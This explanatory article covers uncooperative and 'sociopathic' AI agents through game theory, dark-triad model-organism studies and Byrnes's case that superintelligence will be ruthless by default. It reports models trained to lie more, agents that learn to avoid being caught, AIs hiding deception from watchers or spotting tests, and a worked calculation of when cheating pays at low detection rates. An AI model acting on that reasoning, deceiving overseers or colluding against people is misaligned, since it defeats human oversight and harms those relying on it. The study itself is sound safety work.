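# Sociopathic and other uncooperative AI agents, and whether cooperation can be reliably elicited

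## What it means for an AI agent to be uncooperative

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions to pursue a goal. Most agents today consist of a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text) with memory and tools such as a web browser or a command line. These agents increasingly deal with one another. For example, an agent can assign parts of a coding project to several others, review code that another agent wrote, or negotiate with an agent that works for a different company. The agents may have different developers, instructions and goals, and one can often gain at another's expense.

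An agent is uncooperative, roughly, when it takes gains for itself even though everyone would do better if everyone held back. Economists and computer scientists study this behavior with games, which are situations with fixed choices and a known payoff for every combination of choices. Games leave out most of what happens in a real office or market, but they let an observer see exactly what an agent took and what it gave up. Much of the experimental work on uncooperative AI uses one of four games.

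### Four games

The simplest example is the prisoner's dilemma, which game theorists usually credit to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in 1950. In the story that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the police hold two bank robbers in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, they get only token sentences on a firearms charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting.

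The political scientist Robert Axelrod later ran computer tournaments of the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. *Background to Axelrod's Tournament*, part of the manual for the Axelrod software library, uses the same payoffs. In each cell below, the first number is one's own payoff and the second is the partner's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
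| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects, so it is the better choice whatever the partner does. But if both players defect, each gets 1, when each could have had 3. A situation is a social dilemma if each party does better by not cooperating, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates than if everyone does. The dilemma depends only on the order of the four payoffs, but many writers also require that steady cooperation give each player at least as much on average as taking turns exploiting each other. These payoffs meet that condition, since 3 is more than 2.5, the average of 5 and 0.

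The public goods game extends the same problem to a group. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a three-player version. Its payoffs work as if each player had one unit and could put it into a common pot, which grows by half and is then split equally among all three players, whether or not they contributed. Each unit contributed therefore returns half a unit to every player, including the one who contributed it. If all three contribute, each ends with 1.5 units, compared with 1 if nobody does. If only two contribute, they end with 1 unit each and the free-rider ends with 2.

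In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over money, and a trustee decides whether to share the proceeds. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues used, the two choose at the same time. If the investor invests, each gets 10 when the trustee shares, while the investor gets nothing and the trustee 20 when the trustee keeps everything. If the investor stays out, the investor gets 6 and the trustee 2 when the trustee chose to share, while each gets 4 when the trustee chose to keep. The trustee therefore earns more by choosing to keep, whatever the investor does. A purely selfish investor should invest if they expect the trustee to share with a probability above one half, and should otherwise stay out.

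The last of the four is the Governance of the Commons Simulation (GovSim), from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Five language-model agents fish in one lake, which holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately states how much it wants to catch, the simulation carries out all the catches at once, and everyone learns who took what. The agents can then talk freely. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses and nobody catches anything more. A run lasts at most twelve months.

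The group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, or 10 per agent, because the 50 tons left behind grow back to 100. If it takes 60, the remaining 40 grow only to 80, and the sustainable catch for the next month drops to 40. Five agents who each take 10 tons a month finish the year with 120 tons apiece. If they each take 20 tons in the first month instead, they empty the lake and finish with 20. Even a selfish agent therefore has good reason to hold back, provided it can see that far ahead and expects the others to do the same. GovSim also includes a shared pasture and a polluted river, which follow the same arithmetic.

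### How much an agent cares about its partner

The payoffs describe what an agent receives, and what it does with them depends on what it wants. A simple way to express concern for others is to add the partner's payoff to one's own with a weight w:

U = own payoff + w × partner's payoff

The economist David Levine's model of social preferences has this general form, as *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (2025) describes it. An agent with w = 1 counts a partner's gain exactly as it counts its own. An agent with w = 0 is indifferent: the partner's payoff does not enter into its choice at all. An agent with a negative w is spiteful and treats a partner's loss as a gain. (Psychologists estimate a similar weight in people with tests of social value orientation.)

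Suppose an agent in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma gives its partner's points a weight of w relative to its own. Against a partner who cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so the agent cooperates only if w exceeds 2/3. Against a partner who defects, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so the agent cooperates only if w exceeds 1/4. The second threshold is lower because an agent that cooperates with a defector loses 1 point and gives the partner 4, whereas one that cooperates with a cooperator loses 2 points and gives the partner 3.

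This odd result is a reason to be cautious about equating concern for others with cooperation. An agent with w = 1/2 defects against a partner who cooperates and cooperates with one who defects, which is nearly the opposite of what most people consider decent. An agent with w above 2/3 cooperates with everybody, even a partner who always defects, taking 5 points per encounter and leaving it with none, so its concern for others does not protect it from exploitation.

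The formula also leaves out fairness. In the trust game, sharing moves 10 points from the trustee to the investor, so a trustee who follows the formula will share only if w exceeds 1, meaning it cares more about the investor than about itself. A trustee who splits the money evenly is more likely motivated by a dislike of unequal outcomes. *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* also covers some economic models that include this dislike.

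The value of w is also not fixed for a given AI model. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) placed five leading models in seven work settings with another model and recorded how often they showed welfare regard, meaning consideration of how one's actions might benefit or harm another for its own sake. In one setting, a model could give up places in a crowded computing queue so that a newcomer could get its jobs done. Averaged over the settings, a model's rate of welfare regard differed by up to 13 percentage points between partners from its own model family and partners from other families. Within a single setting, the rate differed by as much as 75 points across partners. The study measured only apparent regard, since a model may give up its place in a queue for reasons unrelated to the newcomer's welfare. At best, then, w describes how an agent acts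 towards a particular partner in a particular setting.

### Cooperation without concern

An agent with w = 0 can still cooperate if it expects to meet the same partner again. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and neither knows which round will be the last. Each agent values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, where δ can represent either impatience or the probability that there will be a next round. Suppose also that the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, a strategy called GRIM.

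An agent that defects now gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2, but in every later round it gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. If the agent values each round at δ times the one before, the present value of these losses is 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + …, or 2δ/(1 − δ). This is at least as large as the gain when δ is 1/2 or more. An agent with no concern for its partner can therefore sustain cooperation if it values each round at least half as much as the one before.

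The same steps with the weight w put back in give a general condition, which holds for w up to 1/4:

δ ≥ (2 − 3w) / (4 − w)

Repeating the game makes cooperation far easier to elicit from indifferent agents than from spiteful ones. A mildly spiteful agent with w = −1/2 needs a δ of about 0.78 before cooperation is in its interest. An agent with w = −1 cares only about the difference between the two scores, so it needs δ = 1, which is impossible for an agent that discounts the future at all.

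There are limits to this result. If both players know which round is the last, each has reason to defect in it; but then good conduct in the round before buys nothing, so each defects there too, and the argument runs back to the start. And two players who defect in every round are also in equilibrium, in the sense that neither gains by changing course alone. Repetition makes cooperation possible for selfish agents without guaranteeing it. (Contracts and reputation records can do similar work where agents meet only once.)

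An agent's behavior is a poor guide to its disposition. An agent that is indifferent to others may cooperate every time in a long relationship, but it will stop once the relationship is no longer worth more to it than what it could gain by defecting.

### Sociopathy and the dark triad in people

The word "sociopathic" comes from human psychology, where its use is not settled. Hervey Cleckley's classic account of psychopathy describes people who are manipulative, egocentric, impulsive and deceitful and who behave antisocially. Some writers reserve "sociopathy" for criminal conduct that they trace to upbringing. Balbuena, Kolla and Logan (2026), in *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation*, treat the two terms as interchangeable because they think the distinctions probably reflect academic disciplines more than the people described. The traits come in degrees, and most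 people who have them strongly are not violent.

Psychologists often study psychopathy together with Machiavellianism and narcissism, and call the three the dark triad. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate others strategically, narcissism combines grandiosity with entitlement, and psychopathy combines a lack of feeling for others with impulsive antisocial behaviour. *Exploitation Without Deception* (Berg and Lulla, 2026) describes a pattern of empathy that all three share. People high in these traits can tell what others feel (cognitive empathy) but do not share the feeling (affective empathy). Cognitive empathy makes manipulation possible, and the lack of affective empathy removes a restraint on it.

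Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, tested 318 people with questionnaires and behavioural tasks and found much the same. Weak affective empathy predicted psychopathy scores. Cognitive empathy did not improve that prediction and was associated with higher narcissism. On this account, the three Dark Triad traits share a core tendency to maximise one's own benefit while disregarding, accepting or even provoking harm to others. In the formula, disregard corresponds to a w of zero and the wish to provoke harm to a negative w.

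One would expect such people to defect more. Balbuena and colleagues tested this with male students at a Canadian university. They selected 31 students from the highest-scoring quarter and 29 from the lowest-scoring quarter of 448 who had filled in a psychopathy questionnaire. The students played 40 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in fixed pairs, back to back and without talking. They earned a cent per point on top of a fixed payment. The payoffs were the same as in the table above, except that mutual cooperation paid 2.5.

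High scorers were not detectably more likely to defect. Their odds of defecting were 1.35 times those of low scorers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 2.47, which is compatible with either no difference or a large one. The groups differed more clearly after a partner had defected, when high scorers defected in return 78% of the time and low scorers 68%. High scorers defected unprovoked 42% of the time and low scorers 45%. When high scorers were paired with each other, each earned about one point less per round after adjustment for other factors. The sample of sixty students was small and provides little evidence about clinical psychopaths, and nobody asked the players whether they retaliated out of anger or in self-defence.

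*The effect of psychopathy on cooperative strategies in an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports mixed results from other studies. One of the earliest experiments also found no extra defection among men high in psychopathic traits. A later one found less cooperation, but only in men, and prison samples showed less cooperation too. Psychopathy evidently lowers cooperation in some groups and games, but psychopaths do not always defect.

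### Where the analogy to AI is weak

The human concept of psychopathy is misleading in several ways when applied to an AI agent, one of which concerns patience. *Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates* points out that Cleckley's description of psychopaths overlaps only partly with *homo oeconomicus*, the purely self-interested agent of economic theory. Impulsiveness is an obvious mismatch. An impulsive psychopath gives little weight to the future (a low δ) as well as to other people (a low w), and so throws away relationships that would have been beneficial. An AI agent could well be indifferent to others but patient. It would then look more cooperative than a human psychopath for as long as it benefited from cooperating, and might be more dangerous as a result.

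A second difficulty is that traits that usually occur together in people can occur separately in a model. Berg and Lulla increased dark-triad tendencies (narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism) in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, by steering, which means altering a model's internal activations while it runs. The model became more willing to exploit others. For example, its willingness to report a colleague's error for personal advantage rose from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale. Its willingness to deceive did not change, either in written scenarios or in a game in which one player can send another a false message. But when Lulla and colleagues produced dark-triad models by further training, those models told an average of 1.44 lies in three trials, compared with 1.03 for the unaltered models. Which traits occur together seems to depend on the model and on how the researchers induced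 them. Training did not fully separate the three dark-triad traits either, since models trained towards narcissism or psychopathy still scored highest on Machiavellianism.

The distinction between knowing and sharing an emotion assumes someone who has emotions, and an empathy questionnaire records only a model's description of itself, which may not match its behavior. In one condition of their experiment, Berg and Lulla steered the model with internal features chosen by their labels, such as "Narcissistic". This raised the model's questionnaire scores but did not change its choices in the scenarios.

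"Sociopathic" is best defined by conduct. A sociopathic agent gives no weight to the interests of others and will deceive or harm them when that serves its goal, regardless of what, if anything, it feels.

### Five causes of uncooperative conduct

One possible explanation for an agent that overfishes a lake or cheats a partner is that it is sociopathic, in the sense of being indifferent to others. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du et al., 2025) lists six uncooperative behaviours for language-model agents. One of them, greedy exploitation, fits indifference well. The agent takes more than its fair share, often behind polite language. An indifferent agent bears its partner no ill will, so in a single encounter it will not give up any of its own payoff to make the partner worse off. It also stops exploiting the partner once exploitation no longer benefits it.

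With w = −1/2, a spiteful agent gives up as much as half a point to take one point away from its partner. Kulshreshtha and colleagues connect spite with punishment, by which they mean harming rule-breakers or rivals even when this also harms oneself. But punishment need not come from spite. It made cooperation worthwhile in the repeated game, where even a perfectly indifferent player can carry it out. Spite can also arise without anyone intending it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes one way this can happen: if developers select agents by their performance relative to other agents, one agent's loss becomes another's gain, so a trait much like spite can help an agent get selected.

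An agent that distrusts others may defect just as a selfish one does, but for different reasons. Distrust plays no role in a one-off prisoner's dilemma if the player is selfish, because defecting pays off better whatever the partner does. In the trust game, the investor's choice depends on whether it trusts the other player, and in GovSim an agent that expects the others to empty the lake gains little by leaving fish in it. Kulshreshtha and colleagues use the term "panic buying" for cases where an agent defects early for fear that others will do so first, and so helps to create the scarcity it feared. Distrust may also explain why, in the experiment with Canadian students, pairs of low scorers defected about as often as pairs of high scorers. Balbuena and colleagues suggest that the low scorers did not trust each other, since defecting guaranteed at least 1 point and cooperating risked getting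 none.

Some agents fail to cooperate only because they are incompetent. The smallest models that Piatti and colleagues tested in GovSim always exhausted the shared resource within the first month, so they ended up with far less than if they had shown restraint. A selfish agent that understood the game would not do this. The researchers concluded that most models failed because they could not work out how their catches would affect the group in the long term. When the prompt asked agents to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did, the resource lasted significantly longer. This supports the researchers' conclusion but does not prove it, because asking "what if everybody did this?" is a moral argument as well as an aid to calculation.

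Finally, an agent may be uncooperative while doing exactly what its user asked. Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning each agent with its own user cannot prevent conflict where the users' interests diverge. In their example, an assistant serves its user but harms everyone else by reserving a table at every restaurant in town so that the user can choose later and cancel the rest.

Agents can fail to cooperate even when they share a goal, if they have learned incompatible rules for achieving it. Hammond and colleagues gave one copy of GPT-3.5 further training on American driving conventions, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull to the left. The two specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for unspecialised models. Hammond and colleagues call these failures miscoordination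 and use "conflict" only for failures between agents with different goals.

Almost any of these explanations could account for a single defection, but they call for different remedies, so it helps to tell them apart. If an agent starts to cooperate once it is certain that its partner will, it was distrustful. If it gives up some of its own payoff to lower its partner's, with no future rounds in which the punishment could change the partner's behavior, it is spiteful. If it behaves differently after a plain explanation of the consequences, it had not understood them. If it behaves differently under new instructions, the cause lay with whoever wrote the original ones.

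### How a model acquires a disposition

A disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way towards others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns against treating AI systems as human, but holds that it increasingly makes sense to speak of their dispositions as these systems interact in more open-ended ways. A language model can acquire a disposition in four main ways.

The quickest way to make a model uncooperative is with a prompt, a text that it receives before it begins its task. Piatti and colleagues produced a selfish newcomer for GovSim by telling it to maximise its own profit and to be indifferent to the welfare of others. Berg and Lulla scored their model on a twelve-item test of everyday choices, where 1 is the most considerate answer and 5 the darkest. It averaged 1.38 without any special prompt and 4.83 after a short prompt describing it as deeply Machiavellian. A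 disposition of this kind is a persona, a character that the model plays, and anyone who controls the prompt can replace it.

Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, changes the model itself, so the disposition remains when the prompt is gone. It can take very little data. Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on sets of as few as 36 personality questionnaire items, each with the answer that someone extreme in the trait would give. None of the items told a model to deceive or harm anyone, yet the effects spread well beyond questionnaires. Unaltered models endorsed a harmful act in 22.3% of dilemmas in which neither duty nor good consequences could justify it, compared with 44.3% for models trained on all three dark traits together. That training also made the models worse at following ordinary instructions, so they may be a poor guide to how a working agent with the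 same traits would act.

Steering does not change the model's parameters and works only while the researcher applies it. Berg and Lulla found internal features that were more active when the model answered as a dark character than when it answered as a kind one, and amplified three of them. The average on the same twelve-item test rose from 1.38 to 2.15, a much smaller increase than the prompt produced. When they amplified five features, the model mostly stopped giving usable answers.

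Most dispositions come from ordinary training, not from deliberate attempts to make an agent selfish or kind. Cassel and colleagues compared five models that had no persona and found that they still differed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most apparent concern for other agents on average, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed the least. Such rankings can mislead, because a model with a low average may still score high on one kind of behavior. xAI's Grok 4.3 had the second-lowest average and almost never comforted another agent, but it was the most willing of the five to give up its own place in the computing queue.

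## The view that highly capable AI will be ruthless by default

Some researchers expect AI much more capable than today's to be sociopathic unless somebody invents a way to prevent it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, argues this in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), an imagined conversation with an optimist. He expects artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far outstrips human abilities, to lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its goals, and not to care whether anyone lives or dies. In the earlier formula, its w would be zero. When Liron Shapira pressed him for his probability of doom in the interview *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly* (2026), Byrnes said 90%, with caveats about what such a number means.

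### The argument

Byrnes starts from the abilities a superintelligence would need, such as building an innovative company over several years without human help or founding a new field of science. An agent that chose its actions at random would almost never do either, so something must explain how a superintelligence finds the actions that work.

He thinks only two explanations work in practice. One is what he calls consequentialism, in which the agent has desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfill them. (Moral philosophers use the word differently, for the view that results determine whether an act is right.) Reinforcement learning and model-based planning both work this way. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high numerical score, called the reward. In model-based planning, a program predicts the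 results of possible actions and picks the best one. The other explanation is imitation, in which developers train a model to predict what a skilled person would do, and the model then does that.

On this account, search is ruthless by default because it looks for any action that raises the score, including actions the designer would have forbidden if they had thought of them. *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (2026), Byrnes's later restatement, gives an example from a student project that used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the programs that score best, to produce programs that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. The winning program requested moves so far away that its opponent crashed. Byrnes thinks the same process would corrupt well-meant rules. For example, an agent that loses points when caught lying would learn to avoid getting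 caught. Designers would have to prevent this deliberately, and he believes nobody yet knows how.

Imitating people does not have this problem, since most people are not ruthless. But Byrnes doubts that imitation can take an AI far beyond what people already know. Humanity invented language, science and industry without anyone supplying the training data, and there is an enormous market for AI that can do the same. So either language models remain imitators and some other kind of AI eventually overtakes them, which is what Byrnes expects, or developers push language models past human knowledge by having them rely much more on search. In both cases, he argues, superintelligence relies on search and so is ruthless by default.

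Few critics dispute that impressive feats need an explanation. One commenter objected that Byrnes was reasoning about a hypothetical machine, which people worried about AI had chosen to discuss because it was the most worrying. Byrnes's best answer is that people will keep trying to build AI that can run a company for years if it is worth as much as he thinks.

### Why he exempts today's language models

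Byrnes does not think present language models are ruthless sociopaths, though he thinks they sometimes act a little like it. They learn mostly by imitation, first from vast amounts of text and then from examples of good answers. Cohen and Hutter similarly argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. Imitators can still behave badly without causing extinction. Byrnes gives the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot of 2023, which he describes as badly misaligned, but in a very human way.

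Others do call present models sociopathic, but for a different reason. Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, reports on researchers at the University of Southern California who point out that AI feels nothing for others and, unlike a human sociopath, has no fear for itself. Byrnes's argument is about how an agent chooses what to do, not what it feels, so it would apply just as well to an AI that had feelings but no concern for anyone else's.

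One objection to the exemption is that language models no longer learn by imitation alone. Victor Levoso, commenting on Byrnes's post, pointed to the growing share of reinforcement learning in their training. In the most common recent form, the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers.

Byrnes replied in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026). A model that imitates text learns something from every word, while a model trained by reinforcement learning on a long problem may learn only whether it succeeded. By his rough estimate, reinforcement learning could take up half of all training computation and still supply only 0.01% of the information. In a made-up example, he has imitation raise the chance of completing a task from about 1 in 10^100 to 1 in 1,000, and reinforcement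 learning raise it from there to 90%. Measured in doublings of the chance of success, imitation contributes 322 and reinforcement learning about 10. Byrnes adds that models still reason in fairly readable language, although nothing in the reward requires them to.

These figures are weak evidence of what a model wants. A commenter observed that a model's goals and dispositions may take up very little information and still matter far more to safety than the millions of facts it has learned. Byrnes broadly agreed, and said he could not work out from first principles how fast reinforcement learning would reduce the niceness that comes from imitation. He thinks the reduction has already begun, and calls this a bad sign because much more reinforcement learning is coming. His exemption is therefore a matter of degree and may not last.

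### Whether search and imitation can be combined

Another commenter asked how Byrnes knew that there were only two ways to achieve impressive feats, and suggested others, such as a model thinking for a long time and then learning from its own best work. Byrnes expects the mistakes in that work to accumulate until the model gets worse. He concedes that conventional programming can also do impressive things, but not on the scale of superintelligence, and says he would probably have heard of any other promising approach. That is a reasonable guess about the field, but weak support for a premise so important to his argument.

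Models that combine learning from human text with search are a bigger problem for him. Levoso suggested that a model which first learns from human text might keep roughly human goals even if it later pursues them by search. If so, even a very effective planner would care about people, because it first learned from text full of people who care about others.

Byrnes explains why he doubts this by imagining millions of language models sealed in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years, with no new human data. He thinks today's kind of model could never develop new sciences on its own, as people did. A system that did would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, or errors would pile up. Whatever made that decision would work like a reward. Over the centuries, what the models learned from this reward would increasingly outweigh what they had absorbed from human text.

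One commenter proposed to keep training the models in good character throughout, and thought this would more likely than not produce nice AI, but was less confident about superintelligence. Byrnes answered that such training works because models learn from human text that people who write that they will be honest usually go on to be honest. The further a model drifts from that text, the less reason there is to expect the training to work. This worry is plausible, but it concerns a system that nobody has built, and neither side can point to an experiment that would settle the question.

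### Whether imitation can go beyond human knowledge

A perfect imitator of people would also imitate how they learn, so it would eventually invent things as people do, an objection Levoso also raised. Byrnes replied that a model can imitate a man before and after a month of studying mathematics, but cannot imitate the change in between well enough to learn a subject that no one has invented.

In the discussion below *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes imagines training a model on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then giving it a linear algebra textbook. He predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the book. The subject's ideas build on one another, so a reader cannot understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices. A human student's brain changes over the weeks she spends learning this, but a language model's weights,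 the numbers set by training, stay the same while it reads. The model also passes the text through a fixed number of processing steps for each word it writes, so it has to make sense of the whole subject afresh every time.

A critic in the same discussion replied that the model can write explanations for itself and build on them later, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write ones it can easily use. Byrnes considers such notes just more textbook material. The critic's other reply, which may matter more in practice, was that automating AI research might not require much learning of this kind, because the field already has most of the concepts it needs.

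Nobody has tried the linear algebra experiment, but AI's recent record in mathematics bears on the question. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that a research version of its model Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but had improved a long-standing partial result on it. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, proved the hypothesis with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

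Byrnes had said that mathematicians could follow earlier AI results using ideas they already had, which is very different from building up a whole field over 200 years. He could say the same about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but then the limit he places on imitation is compatible with solving some of the hardest problems in mathematics. If he instead credits reinforcement learning for the proof, he should expect models like this one to be more ruthless than their predecessors.

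### People as goal-seekers who are not ruthless

Byrnes accepts that people pursue long-term goals well enough to have built a civilization, and that most of them care about at least some other people. He also believes the brain chooses actions by reinforcement learning and search. He thinks people are an exception to the default of ruthlessness because evolution gave them innate social drives, which act as an unusual kind of reward. He concludes that there is probably a way to build a caring AI, and he spends much of his research looking for it in the brain. But evolution could try out countless reward functions, whereas AI developers write theirs by hand and cannot afford millions of large training runs to compare them.

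One commenter thought that the details of the brain might not matter. People evolved under pressure to seem like good allies, and the easiest way to seem like one may have been to be one, since it is hard to pretend for years among people who are good at reading each other. Developers could put AI under similar pressure, and they can watch it far more closely than people can watch one another. Byrnes replied that pretending is tiring mainly for people who are not sociopaths, and that a capable AI could work out what its observers were looking for. If developers penalize signs of deception, the AI may only learn to hide them. Crable mentions a similar concern about threatening an AI with shutdown.

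The human case shows that search can produce agents who care about others, but not how hard it would be to build one. "By default" therefore describes what developers currently know how to do, and one good idea about rewards could make the claim outdated.

### From ruthless to uncooperative

Even a ruthless superintelligence might not defect. Byrnes himself says that a smart, ruthless AI would act cooperatively whenever that was to its advantage. The earlier calculation for the repeated prisoner's dilemma showed when cooperation is advantageous, but it assumed that the partner notices every defection.

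Suppose instead that two agents supply each other with code every day. Careful work counts as cooperating and shoddy work as defecting, with the same payoffs as before. Each agent checks only some of what it receives, so it notices shoddy work with probability p. It keeps cooperating unless it notices shoddy work, in which case it does shoddy work itself from then on.

An indifferent agent with δ = 0.9 gains 2 points by cheating once. If its partner notices, it loses 2 points in every later round, which is worth 18 points now. Cheating therefore pays if 18p is less than 2, or in other words if the chance of detection is below 1 in 9. In general, cooperation pays if

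p ≥ (1 − δ) / δ

When detection is certain, this gives the earlier result that δ must be at least 1/2. The table compares an agent that always cooperates with one that cheats every day until its partner notices.

| Chance of detection per round | Value of always cooperating | Value of cheating until caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 14 |
| 50% | 30 | 17.3 |
| 20% | 30 | 24.3 |
| 11.1% | 30 | 30 |
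| 5% | 30 | 37.6 |

The agent is reliable in the third row and dishonest in the last only because its partner checks less often. Its goals and its indifference to its partner are the same in both. A heavier penalty can partly offset the drop in checking. At a 5% chance of detection, an extra penalty worth 22 points would be just enough to make honesty the better choice. But no penalty deters an agent that is sure nobody will notice. With these payoffs, such an agent does careful work only if it gives its partner's points a weight of more than 2/3.

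Detection also stops deterring cheating when the partner has little left to offer. In the example so far, an agent earns 1 point a round after its partner catches it. If it could instead earn 2.8 points a round on its own, it would do better to cheat even if it were certain to be caught, since it would get 5 points at once and lose only 0.2 in each later round. Byrnes gives essentially this answer to people who expect laws and markets to restrain indifferent AIs. He agrees that such AIs would at first do best by being useful and following the rules, but he expects this to end once they are numerous and capable enough to run the world without people.

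Ruthless AIs might still cooperate well with one another. A commenter suggested that agents able to recognize ruthless AIs would refuse to deal with them, so coalitions of more trustworthy agents would do better. Byrnes answered that this would not help if every superintelligence were ruthless. He also expects ruthless AIs to have ways of cooperating that do not depend on kindness, such as negotiating elaborate contracts, perhaps with the ability to inspect each other's thinking, or jointly designing a successor. Copies of one AI could work together if they all wanted the same state of the world, rather than each wanting something for itself. This could be worse for people than AIs that constantly cheat each other, because the AIs could cooperate closely against human interests.

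### What would count as evidence

Good behavior under observation is weak evidence against Byrnes's view, because a ruthless agent that expects to be caught behaves well too. A more informative test would vary how likely the agent thinks detection is and how much it could gain by cheating. If it still behaved well when confident that no one would ever find out, that would count against indifference. But it is hard to make an agent confident of this, since many models can tell when they are being tested.

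It would also help to give copies of one imitation-trained model increasing amounts of reinforcement learning and compare how they treat a partner who cannot check on them. A steady rise in hidden cheating would support Byrnes, especially if it persisted whatever reward the developers used. If a better-designed reward eliminated the cheating while the models kept improving, that would be strong evidence against his claim that nobody knows how to prevent ruthlessness.

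Byrnes has named some results that would surprise him. He would definitely be confused if a company trained a model by reinforcement learning alone, without any imitation, and it was not psychopathic. He would probably be confused if a model had so much reinforcement learning that its reasoning was no longer recognizable as any language, and it still was not psychopathic. He might be confused if reinforcement learning produced results that imitation alone would almost never reach, however many attempts the model had. He added that being confused would not necessarily change his mind, since he might find a way to explain the result.

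## The view that cooperation depends on the agent's character

A second view, based on today's deployed language models, is that how an agent treats others depends mostly on its character (its dispositions as a whole), and that developers can shape this character.

The view is most attractive when nobody is watching the agent. In the earlier example of two agents that supply each other with code, only an agent that cared enough about its partner did careful work when it was sure nobody would notice careless work. An agent also takes its character with it into new settings. A company that sends an agent to bargain with strangers can choose what sort of agent to send, but it cannot choose the strangers' goals and often cannot choose the rules.

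Relying on an agent's character for cooperation works only if developers can give the agent the character they want and the agent keeps it in situations they did not foresee. There is much better evidence that developers can shape an agent's character than that the character lasts.

### Prompted personas

The easiest method is to describe a character in the prompt. Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, wrote 20 personas, each with a name, an age and a short history. Beatriz, 21, believes the best of people and forgives easily. Pedro, 28, is charming but thinks only of profit. Four small open models each played every persona in Split or Steal, a game with the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma table above, where splitting counts as cooperating and stealing as defecting. The opponent was always OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, without a persona.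 Each match lasted 15 rounds, and the players chatted in Portuguese before each choice.

Both players split in about 74% of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. Cooperation was this common even though five of the characters were selfish or suspicious and five more were anxious, desperate or vengeful. The trusting and dutiful characters cooperated most consistently. The characters most likely to exploit their opponent belonged to a group that Leon and colleagues labeled analytical. That group had only two members, a detached rationalist and a young man who loves risk, which is too few to support a general claim about analytical people, real or simulated.

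The choice of model also mattered. Microsoft's phi4 and Mistral's Ministral split in every round of most matches, whichever character they were playing, while Google's two Gemma models varied more. A short life story seems to change a model's existing tendencies only slightly. Blunter prompts can have a larger effect, as the Machiavellian prompt did on Berg and Lulla's model, although that model was answering written scenarios, not playing a game.

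Leon and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Sakai and colleagues gave three OpenAI models personalities based on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Agreeable versions of all three models cooperated more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In another experiment that Leon and colleagues cite, models cooperated more when the rules of the game were in English than when they were in Arabic or Mandarin. A persona is therefore a weak basis for trusting an agent, because the language of the rules can also change how it treats its partner.

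### Steering towards agreeableness

Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, used steering to change the same five traits in Mistral-Nemo, a mid-sized open model. For each trait, they used contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponded to more or less of the trait. They then shifted the activations along that direction while the model played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. The payoffs were prison terms of one year each if both players cooperated and three years each if both defected. If only one player defected, that player went free and the other got five years.

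More agreeableness changed the model's play more than any other trait did. The figures below are medians.

| What the model did | Unsteered | More agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated with a partner who always defects | 0% | 44% |
| Cooperated again once a partner stopped defecting | 0% | 75% |
| Retaliated when a partner defected | 100% | 25% |
| Announced one move and made the other | 70% | 0–10% |

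The agreeable model also never defected against a partner who always cooperated. Two agreeable models playing each other served 60% fewer years in total than an unsteered pair. The largest possible reduction is two thirds, which a pair would achieve by going from constant defection to constant cooperation.

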